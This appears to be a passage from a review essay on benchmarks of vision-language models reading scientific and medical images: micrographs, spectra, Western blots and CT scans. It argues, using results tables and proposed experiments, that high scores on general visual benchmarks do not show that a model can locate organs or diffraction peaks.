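Solved examples closed part of this gap. With four examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 46.6 to 68.9 per cent on the steel images and from 50.6 to 81.7 per cent on the alloy. Four examples can't improve how well a model perceives images, so it must already have been able to distinguish many of the textures but not match them to their names. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse with examples than without.

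Lai and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 100 of its own wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 71 per cent to missing knowledge and 27 per cent to vision. The few-shot results point the same way, but this count is weak evidence because a model that misreads a micrograph is unlikely to notice the error.

A model can also answer some questions correctly for the wrong reason. In MatCha's grain size task, the model has to choose whether the grains are on the scale of nanometres, micrometres or millimetres. If the scale bar is marked 200 nanometres, the model can get the right answer by reading the label, without finding a single grain boundary.

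### Images from atoms to finished parts

MaCBench and MatCha don't sort images by the size of what they show, which could matter because an atomic lattice and a cracked metal part look very different. In *Benchmarking Cross-Scale Perception Ability of Large Multimodal Models in Material Science*, Zheng, Chen and Qi (2026) introduced CSMBench, a test made of 1,041 figures from 432 papers. They sorted the figures into four scales using the scale bars and captions: 53 are atomic-scale, 247 nanometre-scale, 649 micrometre-scale and 92 show whole objects.

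In one task, the model chooses the right caption for a figure from four options. In the other, it explains a figure given with its caption, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the text of the original paper.

| Model | Captions, atomic scale (%) | Captions, nanometre scale (%) | Captions, all (%) | Explanations, all (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 Vision | 94.3 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 7.4 |
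| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 6.5 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that performance varies considerably with scale. Several models did worse on atomic images, but each of the 53 figures accounts for almost 2 percentage points of a score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well at both scales in the table.

The high caption scores probably overstate what the models can see. GPT-4.1 made each wrong caption by changing the instrument, the material or a number such as a temperature in the right one. If each wrong caption changes only one kind of detail, a program could find the right caption without the figure by picking the one that agrees with most of the others on every point. A micrograph usually doesn't show whether a furnace was at 950 or 1050 degrees anyway. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the test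 without the figures, which would have shown how much this matters.

The explanations have a related weakness, since the caption already contains much of what a good explanation would mention.

### Reading spectra

MaCBench includes 20 questions about nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectra. The models averaged 35 per cent, not far above the 26 per cent for random choice. When they had to count the peaks instead of working out the molecule, their average rose to 62 per cent. They were better at seeing the peaks than interpreting them, but even their counting was unreliable.

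In *SpectrumWorld*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on SpectrumBench, a larger set of 572 questions covering 14 tasks and more than ten types of spectrum. Eleven tasks are multiple choice with four options. In the other three, the model must produce its own answer, such as a molecule, and GPT-4o marks it. The table shows a selection of the tasks.

| Task | Average of 23 models (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
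|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of spectrum | 89.1 | 96.4 |
| Reading basic features | 70.2 | 90.2 |
| Matching peaks to parts of the molecule | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Judging the quality of the spectrum | 30.7 | 35.0 |
| Choosing the molecule from four options | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Writing the molecule | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The models read basic features fairly well but have more trouble matching the peaks to the molecule. They judge quality hardly better than they would by guessing, and none scored above 39 per cent on this task. Strong and weak models scored so similarly that the questions themselves may be unclear.

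Choosing a molecule is again much easier than writing one, because a model can reject a candidate if a single expected peak is missing, whereas working out a structure from the peaks means searching a huge number of possible molecules. InternS1 got 40 per cent of the writing questions right when it reasoned before answering and none without reasoning. There are only 20 of these questions, but the result suggests that at least one model could extract enough from the spectra to solve some of them.

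A few scores probably understate how well the models read spectra. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right molecule 82.3 per cent of the time, but its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, did so 16.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than random choice. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored zero. Unreadable or refused answers are a more likely cause than a sudden loss of ability.

### Separating perception from reasoning

*Scientists' First Exam* (2025), by the PrismaX Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 830 questions on astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science, grouped by the ability they require. Of these, 202 test perception, such as counting certain peaks in a mass spectrum. Another 503 require subject knowledge, such as inferring a compound's elements from its spectrum. The last 125 require comparing several images. In one task, the model gets the diffraction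 pattern of a mixture and a list of candidate substances, and must identify which three the mixture contains.

| Model | Perception (%) | Understanding (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 29.8 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 26.7 | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 32.0 | 24.8 | 22.9 |

The PrismaX Team compares GPT-4.1 with o3 and infers that newer models have become better at reasoning but not more knowledgeable. The two models' understanding scores are indeed almost identical. But o3 also scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 on perception, so reasoning may help a model read a picture, for instance by letting it check a count.

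Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 8 per cent across the whole test because it reached the team's limit of 1,024 tokens per reply before it finished answering, so its score doesn't measure how well it interprets images.

The test also contains one bounding-box task, on satellite radar images. The 16 models averaged an IoU of about 0.04. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best with 0.24, and the strongest commercial models did no better than the rest. Coordinate formats may again partly explain these results.

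The three groups contain different images and different kinds of question, so their scores can't show whether a model that misreads an image also reasons wrongly about it. *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this with SPUR, a set of 4,264 multiple-choice questions about 1,084 figures from life science papers. Each figure has 14.3 panels on average, including charts, images of stained cells and Western blots, in which the darkness of a band shows how much of a protein is present.

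Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest overall score, 60.6 per cent. It correctly answered 61.3 per cent of the questions about numbers in a panel and 59.7 per cent of those about which panel belongs to which experimental condition. It did better on questions about the direction of an effect, such as whether a drug promotes cell growth, and got 90.3 per cent of them right. It scored 58.9 on questions about the size of the effect.

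A model that misreads four panels in ten would struggle to draw the right conclusion from them nine times in ten. Seeing a direction is easier than reading a value, which explains some of the gap. The rest may come from general knowledge, because a model that knows the drug can often guess what it does. Ding and colleagues tried to prevent such guessing by dropping questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without the figure in at least five of ten attempts. Newer models probably know more than GPT-4o and can guess the answers to more of the remaining questions.

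They then looked at 423 reasoning questions and checked whether Qwen3-VL-30B had read the relevant parts of the figure correctly.

| Prompt | Reasoning correct when perception was correct (%) | Reasoning correct when perception was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71.7 | 32.4 |
| Visualization-of-Thought, which asks the model to write out its reasoning | 98.6 | 9.3 |

Correct reading and correct reasoning are clearly linked here, more closely than location and answers were for SLAKE's organ questions. Part of the link may exist because difficult figures make both harder. Writing out the reasoning tied the model's answers more closely to what it had read, whether or not it had read correctly. Its overall reasoning score rose only from 57.0 to 57.7 per cent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning is therefore unlikely to help when it has misread a panel, and may turn a lucky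 guess into a wrong answer.

Comparing panels remains difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on trends across similar panels fell from 60.7 per cent for questions with one relationship to 34.0 per cent for those with four.

### What newer models have overtaken

The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no mistakes in MaCBench when finding the tallest peak in a clean plot. By 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models were reading basic features from spectra correctly about 90 per cent of the time. MaCBench's average of 74 per cent is therefore out of date.

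Progress on SPUR is less even. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more accurate than GPT-4o on numbers (61.3 against 45.9 per cent) and on the direction of effects (90.3 against 71.2), but slightly less accurate on trends across panels (51.0 against 53.2). The best model on trends was Ministral 3 14B, a small model, with 57.8 per cent.

The newest commercial models in these tests, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from late 2025. Current models are likely to do better, since the newer Claude and GPT generations were better than older ones at drawing boxes in MMBU, which also contains microscope images. It is hard to say how much the weakest results, such as measuring against a scale bar, would improve, because those scores come from 2024 models and were graded with a strict tolerance.

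### Training with experimental images

If models lack both practice with such images and knowledge of the subject, training on images with explanations could improve either. McGrath, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested which in *MATRIX*. They trained copies of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, on materials science text, on 3,056 experimental images with descriptions, or on both. The images were electron micrographs, diffraction patterns, element maps and curves showing how a sample loses weight when heated.

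They tested each copy on new images of these kinds and on written questions without images. GPT-5.1 marked the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. As controls, they repeated the combined training with the images shuffled, the images removed, or the answers shuffled. The table gives averages over the five image types and the three kinds of written question.

| Training | Interpreting images | Written questions |
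|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Text only | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Images with descriptions only | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Both, images shuffled | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Both, images removed | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Both, answers shuffled | under 0.01 | 0.53 |

Training with images clearly improved the interpretation of images. Text alone added 3 points, while matched images added 13 or 14. The controls make it unlikely that the model merely learned the style of the descriptions, because copies trained on the same descriptions with shuffled or missing images ended up worse than the untrained model. Those copies were in effect trained to describe pictures they weren't given, which can teach a model to ignore its input.

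McGrath and colleagues also conclude that training on images improved reasoning on questions without images, but the evidence for this is thinner. Of the 12 points that the combined training added to the written score, 7 to 9 remained when the images were shuffled or missing. That leaves 3 to 5 points for the images, which could be chance in a test of this size. The copy trained only on images and descriptions also improved on the written questions, but the descriptions are text about materials science and may explain the improvement.

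Even the gain on images may come partly from the text in the prompts. The prompts include some background from the original paper, such as the composition of the sample, and the team didn't test the trained models with the images withheld. With 50 images of each type, that test would be easy to run, and it would show how much of the 0.60 comes from the background alone.

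## Why general visual benchmarks do not settle the question

McGrath and colleagues' small model became clearly better at interpreting micrographs and diffraction patterns after training on them. Most people judge new models by general vision benchmarks instead, and the best models now reach about 90 per cent on several of those. These scores are not enough to conclude that finding a kidney or a diffraction peak is no longer hard for the models.

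### What the general benchmarks contain

The best-known benchmark is MMMU, a set of exam questions with figures. *MMMU-Pro* introduced a harder version that leaves out questions text-only models could answer and offers more answer options. It also has a variant that puts the question inside the picture. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 per cent lower on the harder test than on MMMU. It has about 1,700 questions from 30 subjects in six disciplines, including art, business and medicine. In one example, the model has to say what trend a figure shows, and the options include the spread of diseases along the Silk Road and invasions by Mongol tribes.

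Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, a public ranking of 93 models, with 90.6 per cent in September 2026. The top ten models were within 2.5 points of one another, and Vals AI has stopped adding new models because scores have saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon lead another ranking, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, with 89 per cent. Vals AI notes that human experts scored between 76.2 and 88.6 per cent and concludes that the best models are now slightly ahead. This comparison is loose because the human scores come from the original MMMU research, while Vals AI used a version with only four options per question.

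RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate everyday objects. The model gets a photograph and a phrase such as "the man in the red shirt" and must draw a box around the person or object the phrase describes. BLINK consists of multiple-choice questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In one of its tasks, the model chooses which of two boxes on a photograph fits an object better.

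Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, from a company that hosts image datasets, covers similar skills. These were the best scores in November 2026:

| Task | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing labelled boxes around objects | GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.7 |
| Counting | Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.1 |
| Naming a specific thing | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 |
| Reading text | Gemini 4 Carbon | 87.2 |
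| Questions that need reasoning | Gemini 4 Carbon | 91.4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the answers on counting, naming and reasoning, which may help other Google models a little. A program scored the boxes.

### The argument against relying on them

The argument has four premises:

1. The images in general benchmarks differ from scans and spectra.
2. Skill at locating things depends on the kind of image.
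3. Models can earn part of their score without the image.
4. Most general benchmarks reward an answer and not a position.

If these claims are true, a high score on a general visual benchmark doesn't show whether a model can find a kidney or a diffraction peak.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about locating. If a model that finds people and chairs in photographs could find organs in scans equally well, the difference between the images wouldn't matter, and a good RefCOCO score would be good evidence that the model can find organs.

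### How different the images are

General benchmarks include more than everyday photographs. Two of MMMU-Pro's six disciplines are medicine and science. But its headline score averages across 30 subjects. If each subject had the same number of questions, a model that got every question wrong in one of them would lose only about 3 points.

Models are also trained on far fewer scientific images than ordinary ones, at least where developers publish the details. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Innovator-VL*, describe a scientific VLM that they first trained on about 85 million general image-text pairs, leaving out scientific images because they had no large, high-quality collection. They added scientific samples, including structure drawings and images of materials, only in the next stage, where these made up fewer than 5 million of about 46 million samples. The share may well be smaller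 in a general model, since this one was meant for science.

Photographs can also make locating easier, because the main object is often large and central, as in Rayeed and colleagues' animal pictures.

### The same models on ordinary and medical images

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, tested the same models on many kinds of image. They chose 100 of the more than 500,000 datasets on a public platform, avoiding objects common in web images, and spent 1,693 hours labelling and checking them. The benchmark covers 564 kinds of object in seven groups, one of them medical.

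Their measure is average precision (AP), which ranks a model's boxes by confidence and is higher when the correct ones come first. If an image contains two cells and a model draws three boxes, two of them correct, the AP is 1 when the wrong box comes last and 0.67 when it comes first. The published scores are also averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers them. Even standard detectors trained on the full data reached about 55 out of 100.

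The models in this table got the names of the objects and no examples:

| Model | All 100 datasets | Plants and animals | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 15.7 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 22.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.4 | 10.1 | 1.6 |

On ODinW-13, an older test from the same platform with more familiar objects, Grounding DINO scored 49.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7. Robicheaux and colleagues also give a second overall score for Gemini on the 100 datasets, 5.6, without explaining why it differs from the first, so Gemini's exact score on those datasets is uncertain.

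Neither missing confidence scores nor crowded images can explain why Gemini scored six times as high on plants and animals as on medical images. VLMs don't output a confidence score for each box, so the order of their boxes is arbitrary and their AP is lower, but this applies equally to both kinds of images. Crowding is also similar, with about 8 marked objects in each medical image and about 9 in each plant or animal image.

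Obscure names are a more serious problem. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately included some, such as the acronyms DIP and MCP for finger joints, and a model may be able to find a joint without knowing what "MCP" means. To test this, they gave the models written descriptions of the objects. On the medical datasets, Qwen's score rose only from 1.6 to 1.7, and Gemini's fell from 3.5 to 0.9. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that these models have been trained to expect rigid prompts, so the descriptions may not have been a fair test. But Grounding DINO also did worse than the centre box on SLAKE, where the targets have plain names such as "liver".

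*LocAnyMed* allows a more direct check because it gives F1 scores, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for different kinds of medical image. The team didn't further train the models it tested. LocateAnything-3B is a small model built to find things in general images.

| Model | Endoscopy | X-ray | Ultrasound | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.9 | 43.0 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 7.7 |
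| LocateAnything-3B | 41.7 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 7.5 |

All three models did best on endoscopy, where the images are colour pictures from a camera and the target is always a polyp. This fits the idea that models do better the more an image resembles a photograph, but polyps may also be easier to find than most of the structures in the CT slices.

LocateAnything's low scores are also evidence that skill with ordinary images does not transfer easily to medical ones. It scored 10.6 across all four kinds of image, compared with 29.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B, a general model of about the same size. Specialising in finding things in ordinary images evidently gave it no advantage, though Qwen may have seen more medical images in training.

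### Guessing, and answers without positions

MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude questions that don't need the picture, but Asadi and colleagues' stricter filter still removed many. With the pictures, models got most of the remaining questions right, so guessing can't account for the whole score. Having some questions that can be answered without the picture therefore weakens MMMU-Pro only slightly. The problem is even smaller for RefCOCO, because the wording of a request doesn't reveal the coordinates.

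There is better evidence that answering questions and finding positions are different skills. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the exam questions in MMMU-Pro, with 81.5 and 81.3 per cent on Vals AI's ranking. But on Roboflow100-VL, which tests object detection, GPT-5 scored 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3, according to Latent Space's *GPT-5's Vision Checkup*. Latent Space suspects that OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-5 on object detection. If so, OpenAI has probably changed its approach since, because GPT-6.1 Terra now leads the box task in Vision Evals.

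Most general benchmarks do not score positions, but RefCOCO and the box task in Vision Evals do. RefCOCO is still often easier than practical tasks because the requested object is always in the image, whereas a radiologist looking for a lesion usually does not know whether there is one. Robicheaux and colleagues measured how much this matters on ODinW-13. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a published score of 43.1 when the test named only the objects present in each image. It scored 30.9 when they named every kind of object in the dataset, so that the model also had to leave out the absent ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.9 to 33.7.

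### Stronger general models also do better on scans

General benchmarks give some indication of how well a model handles medical images, since the strongest general models also lead the medical benchmarks. In MMBU's main comparison, Claude Opus 5 had the best score in all eight formats, ahead of every medically adapted model. In the later comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest averages.

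Vals AI's scores can be set beside the box scores that Chen and colleagues measured on SLAKE:

| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) | Acceptable boxes on SLAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3 | 3.6 |

The two columns put the models in almost the same order. The five commercial models in MMBU's main comparison show a similar pattern, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which has an oddly low MMMU-Pro score of 46.1. General progress is therefore some evidence of progress on scans, and a hospital choosing a model without any medical test would do better with a strong general model than a weak one.

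But general benchmarks show only how models rank. GPT-5.5 gets 88 per cent of the exam questions right but fails to draw an acceptable box for 82 per cent of the SLAKE targets. MMBU uses exactly the images and tasks in question, and the best average on it is 45.3 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B scored 83.9 per cent on MMMU-Pro and 65.7 on the box task in Vision Evals, but wrote an acceptable box for only 1.3 per cent of MMBU's targets. Differences in coordinate format and scoring may explain part of that last gap, but probably not most of it.

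General benchmark scores are also becoming less useful for ranking models. Vals AI estimates a standard deviation of about 1 point, so its scores can barely separate the top ten models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same exam score but differ greatly at detection.

Robicheaux and colleagues found that larger versions of an ordinary object detector can score much higher on a general test but only slightly higher on other data. Scores on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs behind RefCOCO, rose from 37.4 for the smallest YOLO model they compared to 51.5 for the largest. On Roboflow100-VL, the same models' scores rose only from 54.9 to 56.5 after full training on each of its datasets.

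### A little training on boxes

Another reply is that the gap hardly matters because a little training data can close it. Chen and colleagues' small model learned to draw much better boxes on SLAKE from a modest number of location requests. Robicheaux and colleagues gave Grounding DINO ten labeled examples of each kind of object, and its AP on the medical datasets rose from 2.1 to 17.9. They also ran a competition on 20 of the datasets, and the winning team reached 42.8 on the medical ones, where Grounding DINO had scored 0.4 without examples. That isn't far below the team's 55.8 on plants and animals, so the difficulty of medical images is not permanent.

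Putting examples in the prompt is much less effective than training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.2 on the medical datasets with example images and descriptions, compared with 3.5 with names alone. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) reports mixed results for finding cells. In one set-up, the detection score for the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.06 without examples to 0.21 with three, while GPT-5's score stayed at 0.07 to 0.08 regardless of the number of examples.

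Models trained on medical images can also fail on images from a new source. *LocAnyMed* trained LocateAnything-3B on about 210,000 medical examples, which raised its F1 from 10.6 to 85.6 on held-out images from the same collections. On images from collections it hadn't trained on, it scored 33.6. For CT, its F1 fell from 73.9 to 11.4, although every kind of target in the new scans had also appeared in training. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 37.4 on the new CT scans without this training.

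The specialist detectors the team trained on the same boxes did even worse on new sources. The best of them fell from 82.6 to 1.4 and scored exactly zero on X-ray and ultrasound. Those zeros could come from a mismatch in labels or settings, so I would give them less weight than the CT result.

The training results support the argument in one respect. If a model needs training with bounding boxes on medical images before it can find organs, its earlier general score didn't show that it could find them. Even after that training, a hospital would have to test the model on the hospital's own scans.

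### Leaving the search to another program

A VLM that can call other software may not need to locate anything itself. For a question about the left kidney, it could run TotalSegmentator and measure the resulting mask. VoxTell accepts text prompts, so the VLM wouldn't have to supply a bounding box.

Results in *Medical Visual Question Answering on DeepTumorVQA refined 2025b*, a page on the benchmark-score site Wizwand, suggest that this kind of help can matter a great deal. GPT-5 alone averaged 41 on questions about tumours, where random choice scored 37. As part of an agent system called 3DMedAgent, it averaged 66. Qwen3-VL rose from 42 to 61 in the same system. After correction for guessing, GPT-5 went from about 6 per cent of the possible gain over chance to 46 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the system rather than the choice of model, so here too the VLM's general score was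 a poor guide to the result.

For large organs in ordinary scans, the objection seems right, because a doctor who needs the volume of a liver has no reason to care which program found the organ. The objection is weaker for targets that the tools handle badly, such as bladder cancer in VoxTell's case. Some tools also depend on the VLM's ability to locate the target. The segmentation program in Hamdi and Hinojosa's work, for example, did much worse with the VLM's boxes than with the true ones.

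A VLM that uses a segmentation tool also has to notice when the tool is wrong. TotalSegmentator confused the liver and the spleen in mirrored scans, and a VLM that can't tell them apart would pass the error on. A tester could measure this by occasionally returning a deliberately shifted or mislabelled mask and counting how often the model flags the error. Even a correct location doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as Chen and colleagues found when they cropped images to the true box.

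The same is true in chemistry. Peak-finding software works well on the numbers from a diffractometer, but a plot in a published paper is a picture that must first be converted back into numbers. The model still has to interpret those numbers, and the models tested in MaCBench often named the wrong type of crystal even when they received the peaks as text.

### What would show transfer

Some newer benchmarks use more scientific images. Artificial Analysis lists VIALS-AA, which asks questions about the evidence in scientific images, and a Google DeepMind test in which agents work with engineering schematics, clinical scans and similar files. Both are closer to the work of a radiologist or chemist than MMMU-Pro, but they score answers or finished documents, so a model could do well on them without being able to locate anything in an image.

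A direct test would ask the same model for bounding boxes in photographs and in scans, with the same prompt and coordinate format. The targets should have plain names and similar sizes, and some requests should name things that aren't in the image. Each score should measure the model's gain over a program that ignores the image and returns the average box for that name. For diffraction plots, the model would give a peak's pixel position as well as its angle, so testers could tell a missed peak from a misread axis. If the model's gains on scans were close to its gains on photographs, its skill would have carried over.

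That comparison still wouldn't show why the skill carried over, since the model might also have trained on scans. A training experiment could show this. One copy of a model would learn to draw boxes around objects in photographs, and a second copy would train on the same photographs with questions that don't involve boxes. Neither copy would train on scans or spectra. If the first copy then drew more accurate boxes than the second on scans from several hospitals, learning to locate objects in photographs would have helped it locate organs.

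Users of commercial models can't run that experiment, but they could check whether general scores predict medical ones. They would fit the relationship on existing models, then predict a new model's score on scans before testing it. The four models in the SLAKE comparison are too few for this, and their MMMU-Pro scores differ by only 7 points. If there were twenty or more models, a general test that still separated them, and predictions accurate to within a few points, the general score could substitute for a medical test.
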